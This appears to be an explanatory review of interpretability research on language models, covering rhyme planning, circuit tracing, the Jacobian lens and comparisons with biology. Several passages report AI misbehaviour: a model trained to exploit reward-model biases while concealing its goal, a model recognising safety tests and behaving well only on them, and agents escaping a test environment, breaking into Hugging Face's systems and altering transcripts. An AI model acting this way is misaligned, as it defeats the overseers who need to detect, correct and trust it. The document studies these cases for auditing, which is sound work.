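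The larger models met both conditions over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to produce "an" before "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always produced "a". Switching off latents for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Multiplying those latents by five helped models that had been producing the wrong article. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the other latents, so the noun latents work partly through later latents that favour the right article.

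In couplets, by contrast, the larger models attended back to the end of the first line when they neared the end of the second, and copied the sound they had to rhyme with. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the latents for that sound and activated those for another, these models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymed about 60% of the time.

To test whether the models had also shaped the line to lead to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the line written under steering, then had the steered model finish each. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing the line written under steering, but it succeeded about equally often with both. So these models retain a rhyme sound without composing the line to fit it. There were a few hints of planning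 within a phrase, such as a latent for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

The newline is not a planning site in every model either. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the newline could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, an SAE latent for words ending in "-ight" was also active on the newline after a couplet's first line, where planning would be useful, but inactive on the newline after the second.

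Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, the intervention worked at only one position, but this was almost always the last token before the rhyme. An effect there does not require planning, because the latent can directly raise the next word's logit. At the newline, the intervention was strong enough to make the chosen word open the line in 703 of 720 samples, but it did not change the rhyme at the end.

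Jacopin had picked latents by the words they promote, which might miss latents that represent a plan. Jacopin therefore ran another test with activation patching and no transcoder, replacing the entire residual stream at the newline, at every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. These small models apparently keep no usable plan at the newline.

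This doesn't contradict the finding in Haiku, which is a different and more capable model, but it does mean that "language models plan their rhymes" is too broad a conclusion. The graph for "rabbit" correctly predicted how one model would behave on that couplet. Only new experiments could show where else the mechanism exists.

### From one prompt to the whole model

Accidental connections between unrelated latents, called interference, make it hard to read the direct weights as a general wiring diagram of the model. A 2025 Anthropic note in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggested that analysing a whole model may depend on being able to ignore these connections.

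Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer small enough to examine one weight at a time. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. The direct path from the current token to the next-token logits has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, connections. The model computes all of them from two matrices containing about 2.1 million numbers in total, so training cannot adjust each connection separately, and improving one can make others worse.

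For example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model can still predict "E" because its other paths suppress "utions".

The researchers scored each connection in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the connection, so a negative value means that the connection does harm. This is the more direct measure, but it is expensive to compute. Effectiveness is a cheaper estimate of how much the connection changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

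$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists what the connection adds to each logit, and the variance weights each token by its probability $p$, so a large weight gets a low score if it promotes a very improbable token. Adding 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.00001 gives a score of about 0.0001, while adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives about 0.1.

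By this measure, the connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times weaker than the most effective connections from "IN", which led to sensible capital-letter endings such as "T" and "E". The filter is imperfect. For a latent that responds to the ends of French words, it moved irrelevant connections to Arabic script down the list but left some harmful connections among the helpful ones. Large weights are not always misleading. A latent for Chinese text had its largest weights to parts of Chinese characters, and those connections were helpful.

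Turner and colleagues found that deleting the least effective 70% of connections across the whole model raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. The model has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every connection between tokens, positions, latents and logits gives about 331 million weights, so deleting 70% still leaves nearly 100 million. From a random sample, they estimate that nearly half of all the connections are at least slightly helpful. Retaining 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 8 million connections, more than twice the number of parameters in the original model.

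Even with a better filter, the diagram of this tiny transformer would therefore be unreadable. Turner and colleagues think the larger problem is the choice of units. The same computation might need far fewer connections if researchers described it using units such as languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens and latents.

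## The tools combined in investigations of model behaviour

Nobody can understand a whole model by reading its weights, so researchers usually start with one puzzling behaviour and use whichever tools help explain it. Two investigations at Anthropic in 2025 combined several of these tools.

### Wrong answers to a harmful-sounding request

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer a two-choice question correctly but get it wrong if the user says beforehand that they plan to do harm with the answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 129 questions and reported the results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025). Accuracy was 100% without the statement of harmful intent and 48.1% with it. Guessing would score about 50%, and a model that always withheld the right answer would score zero.

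One explanation is that the harmful statement changes which answer the model treats as true. To check this, the researchers took a "correct answer" latent from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that has one dictionary for several layers, and added up its activity over the words of each option. The harmful statement lowered the latent's activity on the right option, but the latent was still more active there than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. So information about which option was right was usually present, even when the model's answer did not reflect it.

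Haiku has attention heads that normally attend to the correct option and copy its letter to the output. After a harmful statement, these heads often attended to the wrong option, so the problem had to arise in the heads or before them. If the model had selected the correct option and then reversed its choice in a late layer, the heads would still have attended to the correct option.

The researchers then used attention tracing, which splits an attention head's score into contributions from pairs of latents. On ordinary questions, a latent for needing an answer paired with a "correct answer" latent and raised the right option's score. This pair still raised the score after a harmful statement, but a latent they called "refuse and redirect" interfered. In other text, this latent is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

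The researchers had expected it to lower the score by interacting with "correct answer", but that interaction was negligible. It interacted instead with "harm detection" latents, and this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs.

This could make the wrong option win. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the usual pairing adds 4 to the right option's score and 2 to the wrong one's. If the right option looks more harmful, "refuse and redirect" might subtract 3 from its score and only 0.5 from the wrong one's. The totals would then be 1 and 1.5, so the head would attend more to the wrong option.

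The researchers tested whether the model used this mechanism by steering against the "refuse and redirect" latent alone, which raised accuracy to 93%. They got the same result when they changed only what some middle-layer heads read at the query position. The second intervention is better evidence because it supports both the latent's importance and a particular route through attention.

The account is still incomplete. In the invented example, making the wrong option look more harmful should help, and amplifying "harm detection" on that option did restore accuracy to 81%. Suppressing the same latent on the right option should also help, but it did not do so consistently. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm using many latents across many layers, so suppressing one would not be enough. They also could not explain how SAE-style reconstruction errors interacted with "refuse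 and redirect".

Anthropic's researchers found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, so the mechanism may extend beyond two-choice questions. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. Later training must therefore have either created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions. Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole study like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

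### A model with a hidden goal

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their responses. Reward models can have biases that a language model learns to exploit. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward-model biases, then trained it to act on some of those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, and it learned not to reveal why it behaved this way.

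The model also began to act on biases it had only read about. When asked for a poem, for instance, it added a rhyming verse about having written one. This suggests it had learned a general goal of scoring well with reward models, not just a set of separate behaviours.

The Anthropic team that had traced Haiku's answer about Dallas then studied this model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on ordinary text and the invented documents, but not on dialogues. One latent was active almost exclusively on passages about the Oxford study or its biases. When the team gave the model 100 short dialogues on various subjects, this latent was active in all of them. Without the dialogue format, the same questions and statements activated it in only one of 100 cases, a request for a poem about Paris. One of the biases concerns poems.

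Five other latents that seemed related to the biases were active in 19–100% of the dialogues and at most 3% of the controls. The team concluded that the model represents the biases whenever it acts as the assistant. The latents' activity alone is weak evidence for this, because the transcoder had not been trained on any dialogues. A latent that tracks the biases in documents might respond to something else in the dialogue format.

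The attribution graphs and interventions help here. In the graph for the start of the extra verse, latents for the dialogue format activated the bias latents. These combined with poetry latents to activate latents for adding something to a finished text. The team then suppressed the bias latents and measured how often the model still produced the biased endings:

| Request | Biased ending | Normally | Bias latents suppressed |
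|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | A verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Top law schools | Advice to call 911 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| Top law schools | Encouragement to vote | 56% | 0% |

These results support the claim that the model uses the latents to produce the biased endings. The law-school figures come from only 50 samples, but the drops are large.

A recipe question gave a more complicated result. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. Suppressing the bias latents changed the answer to "vegetables", but the path through those latents in the graph was weak. Stronger paths to "chocolate" came from latents for ordinary cooking subjects such as herbs. The model had apparently learned a direct habit of recommending chocolate, in addition to its general goal. The suppression test alone would have suggested that the hidden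 goal was responsible and would not have revealed the habit.

### What the researchers knew in advance

In the hidden-goal study, the team knew what the goal was and which documents the model had learned it from, so they could look for latents that responded to those documents. The transcoder was more likely to have such latents because its training data included the documents. An auditor without this knowledge would have to find the relevant latents among 10 million. Comparing dialogues would not help much, because the most important latent was active in every one.

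Goel and colleagues had different advantages. They knew the right answer to every question, so they could tell immediately whether an intervention had worked. Kamath and colleagues had already described the answer-selecting heads and the "correct answer" latents. The two studies therefore show that these tools can help explain a known behaviour, but provide much less evidence that the tools would uncover an unknown one.

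### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse-engineering during 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), they explain that near-complete understanding still seemed far off, while very incomplete understanding had already proved useful. They also thought most existing techniques performed poorly on the behaviours that now matter most. These involve "large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought", according to a passage Henry (2026) quotes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*.

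Their own work on SAEs was another reason. They had spent much of 2024 on designs that reconstructed activations better with fewer active latents, but they could not work out from a lower error what SAEs could do. They learned far more from practical tasks, including the disappointing results on harmful requests. They still consider SAEs useful for finding things researchers do not expect.

The team now wants each project to have a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. It also recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only when these fail.

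*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) uses Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well on them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "evaluation awareness" from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda notes that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

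The inference holds only if random directions of the same size do not have the same effect, because steering strongly in any direction might make a model behave worse. Steering also only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use.

Critics of the new approach doubt that proxy tasks are a safe guide. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, objects that the post does not explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. The 0% score in the Sonnet case was a proxy that failed in this way. The researchers became suspicious because the score was so good, but a smaller improvement might not have attracted attention.

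Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies what models represent at other levels of detail.

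Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new risks than with disappointment in the old tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, people who read only what a model writes will miss more. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Explaining such incidents often requires knowing what influenced the model's decision.

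SAEs and circuits remain part of Anthropic's research. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* presented a new design, the turn-averaged SAE, and called SAEs "a valuable tool". The May edition reported that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Making such predictions would be a practical use for circuit analysis.

### Reading activations as words

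Researchers increasingly use methods that translate an activation directly into words. One is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

An older method, the logit lens, takes the residual stream from a middle layer and converts it to logits as if it were the final one. This assumes that every layer represents information in the same way. The Jacobian lens corrects for what later layers usually do to the activation:

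$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final stream at the same or a later position $t'$. Averaging this derivative over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. The model's rescaling and output matrix $W_U$ then convert the result into a score for every token.

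Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the second is the logit of "fake". If later layers always add the first number to the second, the activation (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). For the original activation, the logit lens gives "fake" a score of 0, while the Jacobian lens gives it 1. If later layers did this addition in only half of all contexts, the Jacobian lens would give 0.5 on every prompt. Its reading therefore describes an activation's average effect, which may differ from its effect on the prompt being studied.

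The words that the lens scores highest can be informative. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens also gave high scores to "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". In a model trained to please biased reward models, the top words included "reward" and "bias". In safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when a model had not mentioned being tested. Removing the corresponding directions could reveal malicious behaviour.

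Even then, the word "fake" could refer to a fictional character, a forged document or the test itself, and removing the direction does not show which.

The lens also cannot show everything a model represents. The basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Most of the model's features lie outside the space the lens reads. A model can still write fluently when the contents of that space are suppressed, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. A harmful habit that needs no such reasoning might therefore never appear in the lens.

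Outside researchers broadly agree that the method finds something real, but their results vary. Anthropic published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, along with one by Nanda that replicates some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers the discovery significant but warns against reading too much into explanations that researchers devise after seeing the results. Another researcher failed to replicate the method on GPT-2, but that model is much smaller and older than Claude, so the failure does not rule out the result in Claude.

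Noise may be part of the problem. The J++ lens, an improved version in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), groups similar activations and computes a separate matrix for each group. It then combines these matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it was better than the original at revealing the intermediate facts a model used in its reasoning.

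A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The first describes an activation in whole sentences, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. This resembles SAE training, with text in place of latents.

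A sentence is easier to read than a list of latents, but it can imply more certainty than the evidence supports. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and the two copies could in principle learn to communicate through details that would mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked important findings with other methods. They also tested the method on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with these descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This test is closer to a real audit than the hidden-goal study, although the agents still knew they were investigating a model.

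### Use in assessments of new models

Anthropic has used these tools in several pre-release assessments of its models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model represented that it was in a test without saying so. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, used three interpretability methods, including SAE latents, to examine what the model represented while it misbehaved.

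Such findings can help explain behaviour that other tests have already revealed, but they cannot rule out other harmful tendencies.

Simpler tools are more practical for routine monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the agents' activity and then by more detailed investigations. Probes suit routine monitoring because they take little compute and some of the behaviours to look for are already known.

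Investigators can also study single neurons. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, and used neurons' outputs and the Jacobian lens to find behaviours that fine-tuning had added. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, seemed to hide it instead. An auditor would need the original version to make the same comparison.

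Some serious incidents still leave investigators with only written evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model. METR found that agents had successfully altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out more skilful forgeries that it had missed. The model's activations would have provided a separate source of evidence, though investigators would still have had to interpret them.

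### The remaining case for complete understanding

Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, and they do not call it useless. A commenter on their post argues that requiring research to have a clear path to impact could prevent the most important discoveries. The commenter points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

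Some researchers also think reverse-engineering a network is closer than it looked. Cammarata calls his retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He proposes studying a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running many experiments to test each explanation. This would remove one practical objection to reverse-engineering, that people cannot examine millions of components by hand.

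In August 2026, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic still described the ambition as reading a network like a computer program, with an account that applies in every context. Such an account could expose a hidden goal without anyone having to guess it first. It is still far off, since even the wiring diagram of their one-layer transformer is unreadable.

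## The comparison with a biologist studying a cell

Nobody wrote the procedures that a language model follows, so many interpretability researchers compare their work to biology rather than to reading a program. The comparison is accurate for some weaknesses of the three tools but misleading for others.

### Studying something nobody designed

Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, which works by simple principles but has produced very intricate organisms. Training is also a simple procedure, and the mechanisms it produces seem complicated too. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares a model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

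The comparison is also an argument about method. People saw cells through microscopes before anyone had a theory of what cells do. Lindsey and colleagues think interpretability is at a similar stage, still looking for the right concepts, so they want tools that make few assumptions and can reveal things their users didn't expect. They would judge such a tool, like a microscope, by the discoveries it makes possible. They use this argument to justify publishing detailed studies of single prompts before they can say how general the findings are.

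A comparison with physics would favour different research. Chris Olah observes in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) that analogies with physics encourage people to zoom out, while analogies with biology encourage them to look closely at internal structure. *Interpretability through two lenses* describes the physicist's hope as finding something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models, instead of studying one circuit after another.

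### Stains, knockouts and wiring diagrams

A sparse autoencoder is a little like a stain, which colours some of a cell's structures and leaves others clear. A biologist wouldn't conclude that a structure is absent because the stain didn't colour it. Likewise, finding no latent for a concept is poor evidence that a model lacks that concept.

Ablation and patching resemble gene knockouts, in which a biologist disables a gene and looks for what changes. In both fields, redundancy can hide the effect. Hu and colleagues describe a region on each side of the mouse brain whose activity predicts which movement the mouse is about to make. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Silencing only one side would have made that side look unimportant, because either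 side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, much as other heads in GPT-2 small take over from the name movers.

Interventions can also exaggerate a part's role. Hu and colleagues point out that briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. A researcher can wait to see whether a finch's singing recovers, but a language model's weights do not change during an experiment. Any compensation happens within the same run, so waiting cannot separate a component's own role from the disruption that removing it causes.

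Lindsey and colleagues compare circuit tracing to drawing a wiring diagram of the brain. The comparison is loose, because a brain's wiring diagram covers every connection the animal might use, while an attribution graph covers only those that mattered on one prompt. But the graphs contain patterns that biologists recognise. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" promotes "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". The biologist Uri Alon, who catalogued such patterns, called motifs, calls this one a coherent feedforward loop.

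The same motif may do a different job in a neural network than in a cell. In a cell, a gene that needs both inputs of such a loop may not respond to a brief signal, because the protein in the middle takes time to build up. Nothing builds up in this way while a transformer processes a token. Olah also notes that the standard methods for studying motifs assume most possible connections are missing, which is not true of an ordinary neural network.

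### Where the comparison fails

#### Parts without a boundary

A cell has a membrane, so biologists with different microscopes can agree on where it ends. *Neural networks and the human body* makes the same point about organs, whose boundaries give medicine an obvious scale at which to start. A latent has no such boundary, and its direction depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity rule and often the random seed. Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking their own comparison between features and cells too literally for a similar reason.

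Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that simple biological constraints, such as the fact that a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, make the responses of single neurons meaningful. This helps explain why a brain's units are more natural. Suppose two neurons respond to one object with (1, 0) and to another with (0, 1). Rotating both responses by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The rotated responses carry the same information, but no brain could use them, because the second needs a negative firing rate. The residual stream has no such restriction, so its coordinates are arbitrary. An MLP neuron, however, has its own nonlinear function, which makes it a better counterpart to a cell than a latent is.

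#### A diagram of a substitute

A stained slice of tissue is still part of the animal, while an attribution graph describes a replacement model.

Biologists also use substitutes, such as mice in drug tests, but they don't make the mice by fitting them to human responses. Researchers train a transcoder to imitate the original layer, so similar outputs are weaker evidence of a similar mechanism than they would be if the two had arisen separately. Only experiments on the original model can show whether the graph applies to it.

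#### Exact measurements

Researchers can already read everything in a neural network, so the word "microscope" misleads by suggesting that the main difficulty is seeing. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that, unlike neuroscientists, they can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, return later to exactly the same neurons, and read the strength of every connection. *Visualizing Weights* points out that a map of a brain's connections shows which neurons connect, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

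Researchers in different places can even study the same individual. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 4c:447 of the image classifier InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas no two mice have the same neurons. (This applies only to models whose weights are public, so not to Haiku.)

Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected better instruments to move neuroscience's bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. In interpretability research, interpretation was the bottleneck from the start, because researchers can read a network's activations exactly. A larger SAE is therefore not much like a stronger lens, since it divides the same activations in a different way, which may be better or worse.

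#### No common ancestor

A mouse and a human inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor, so it is a reasonable first guess that a discovery in one also holds in the other. Two models trained from separate random starting points inherit nothing from each other. Any parts they share must come from something like similar data, tasks or design. Olah compares this to convergent evolution, as when dolphins and bats separately evolved echolocation.

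Different models do seem to converge. Every image model Olah had studied contained units that compare fine detail with coarse detail, although some of the largest models split them into more specific units. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2026 that some researchers say language and image models represent the world more similarly as they grow more powerful. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even when different components carried it out. Findings about algorithms may therefore transfer more often than findings about particular heads or latents.

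Still, researchers have to check whether a finding in one model holds in another. Lindsey and colleagues found newline planning in Haiku, but it did not appear in the small open models that Jacopin tested. Models generally don't share an ancestor as cells do, except when developers fine-tune one model for different purposes and each version inherits its weights.

### Lazebnik's radio

Some biologists doubt that these methods lead to understanding even in biology. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) wrote that scientists in his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves, were publishing about 10,000 papers a year. More than 23,000 papers existed on a single protein, p53, yet what it did seemed more mysterious than ever. To find out whether the approach was at fault, he imagined applying it to a broken transistor radio, which has about a hundred parts and which engineers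 already understand.

His biologists first buy a large supply of identical working radios. They open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and start removing parts one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music. It connects the radio to a long metal rod, which becomes the Most Important Component. Another laboratory then discovers a graphite object that some radios need instead of the rod, and calls it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone finds a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. (The parts are presumably two aerials for different wavebands.)

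In the end the biologists have listed every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. The list lets them repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because they can see which part is damaged and replace it. It doesn't help if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because those parts look the same and are connected the same way as when they are in tune.

Lazebnik blames the language biologists use. They draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram with arrows to everything else, and write that some balance "appears to control" the outcome. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the value of each part, so any engineer can read it, recognise a module such as an amplifier, and calculate what the device will do.

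Lazebnik also answers the objection that cells are too complex for this. A method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one, and how complex something looks depends partly on how well one understands it. Others say biologists know too little to write formal descriptions, but he replies that writing them is how biologists would find out what is missing. When biochemists measured a reaction rate that differed from the calculated one, the difference could lead them to an undiscovered enzyme. The error terms in an attribution graph are similarly useful because they show how much of a calculation the latents leave out.

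### The microprocessor study

Lazebnik's radio was a thought experiment, but *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports a real experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already dissolved the chip's packaging, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. They had used this to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

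For the lesion study, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, so that it stayed switched on. They then checked whether the processor could still start each game and draw its first frame.

| Games that no longer started | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

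The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but not what any of them did. Transistors implement simple operations such as adding two digits, and none is specific to a game, so it would be a mistake to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". If Donkey Kong happened to be the only one of the three games tested that subtracted while starting up, every essential transistor in the subtraction circuit would look specific to it until someone tried a fourth game that also subtracts.

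Other methods failed in ways that are relevant to SAEs. Some transistors switched on most often when the last pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they displayed were not directly related to brightness. Researchers often label an SAE latent using the same kind of evidence. Jonas and Kording also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, rebuilds recorded activity from a small number of components. Some of the six components closely followed real signals in the chip, such as its clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the components did not reveal that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

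Jonas and Kording concede that a brain is not a processor and that they used classic methods instead of the newest ones. They also recorded only a narrow range of activity, because the simulator was too slow to play the games. They think that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that knowing about adders in advance would have let them search for one.

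### Whether full access answers the critics

Jonas and Kording had full access to the chip, so full access to a network does not by itself answer their challenge. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines understanding in a way that explains why access was not enough. Under its definition, reverse-engineering a system means summarising it faithfully in a short description, so storing a complete simulation does not count. The chip's simulator reproduced everything the chip did without summarising it, and the same is true of a file containing a model's weights.

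But access does allow the controlled experiments that Jonas and Kording wanted. Researchers can give a model two prompts that differ in a single word, or all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They can also patch in a value that a component actually takes, instead of forcing it to stay on. These experiments are much closer to running chosen code on a microprocessor than to starting a whole game.

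Such experiments can also show which functions can be disrupted without affecting others. *From Action to Cognition* considers this the main contribution of lesion studies in people, more than locating functions in the brain. For example, the addition experiments on Haiku support the claim that the model handles a sum's last digit and its rough size separately, even if the latents are not units the model itself uses.

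Access also removes one of the obstacles Lazebnik described. A 2010 blog post with the same title as his essay reports that a biologist compared good measurements of gene activity to measurements of the voltages across a radio's parts. In a neural network, researchers can read every activation, which corresponds to a voltage, and every weight, which corresponds to the setting of an adjustable part.

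Interpretability researchers do not have the engineer's diagram. A transformer's equations describe it completely and formally, but at too fine a level, like a list of transistors. An attribution graph is at a more useful level and gives a number for each connection. Its labels, however, are phrases such as "say a capital", which probably have the ambiguity that Lazebnik criticised in biologists' diagrams. Two people could reasonably disagree about what such a latent will do on a new prompt.

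Jonas and Kording take Lazebnik's standard of understanding to be the ability to repair a fault. This is a demanding test for a circuit, but passing it doesn't prove that the circuit is understood. Goel and colleagues restored most of Haiku's accuracy after harmful-sounding requests without fully explaining the mechanism, and Lazebnik's biologists could replace a burnt-out part without knowing how the radio worked.

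#### Knowing what to look for

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the microprocessor study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do what. Engineers have such a theory for chips. They know that chips contain functional modules and control logic, so they can search for them. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites a series of methods for recovering both from a chip's wiring.

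Knowing the task can help in biology too. In one study of the fruit fly's visual system, researchers knew how 64 cell types connect but not the properties of the individual cells and connections. They adjusted the unknown values until a model with this wiring could detect motion, and its predictions then agreed with recordings from 26 studies.

Nobody has a similar list of parts for a language model. Lindsey and colleagues think that guessing the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and that simpler tools can test it afterwards. On this view, SAEs and attribution graphs are useful because researchers can get hypotheses from them. The risk is that those hypotheses are misleading, as in the microprocessor study, where the methods pointed to, for example, transistors for particular games.

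Some systems may have no readable parts. *Book Review*, a review of Alon's book on biological circuits, begins with an engineer who refuses to analyse a circuit evolved by a computer program because nobody had designed it for people to understand. Alon's motifs are evidence that evolved systems can have readable structure. But a book like his tends to include the mechanisms that biologists have understood, so it cannot show how common such mechanisms are. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their case studies, which are all successes.

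Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to try their methods on a chip before trusting them on a brain. Lindsay (2022) proposed using artificial networks for the same purpose in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Interpretability researchers run similar tests, for example on artificial activations with known features and small transformers that run known programs, but a method that passes these tests can still fail on a trained language model.
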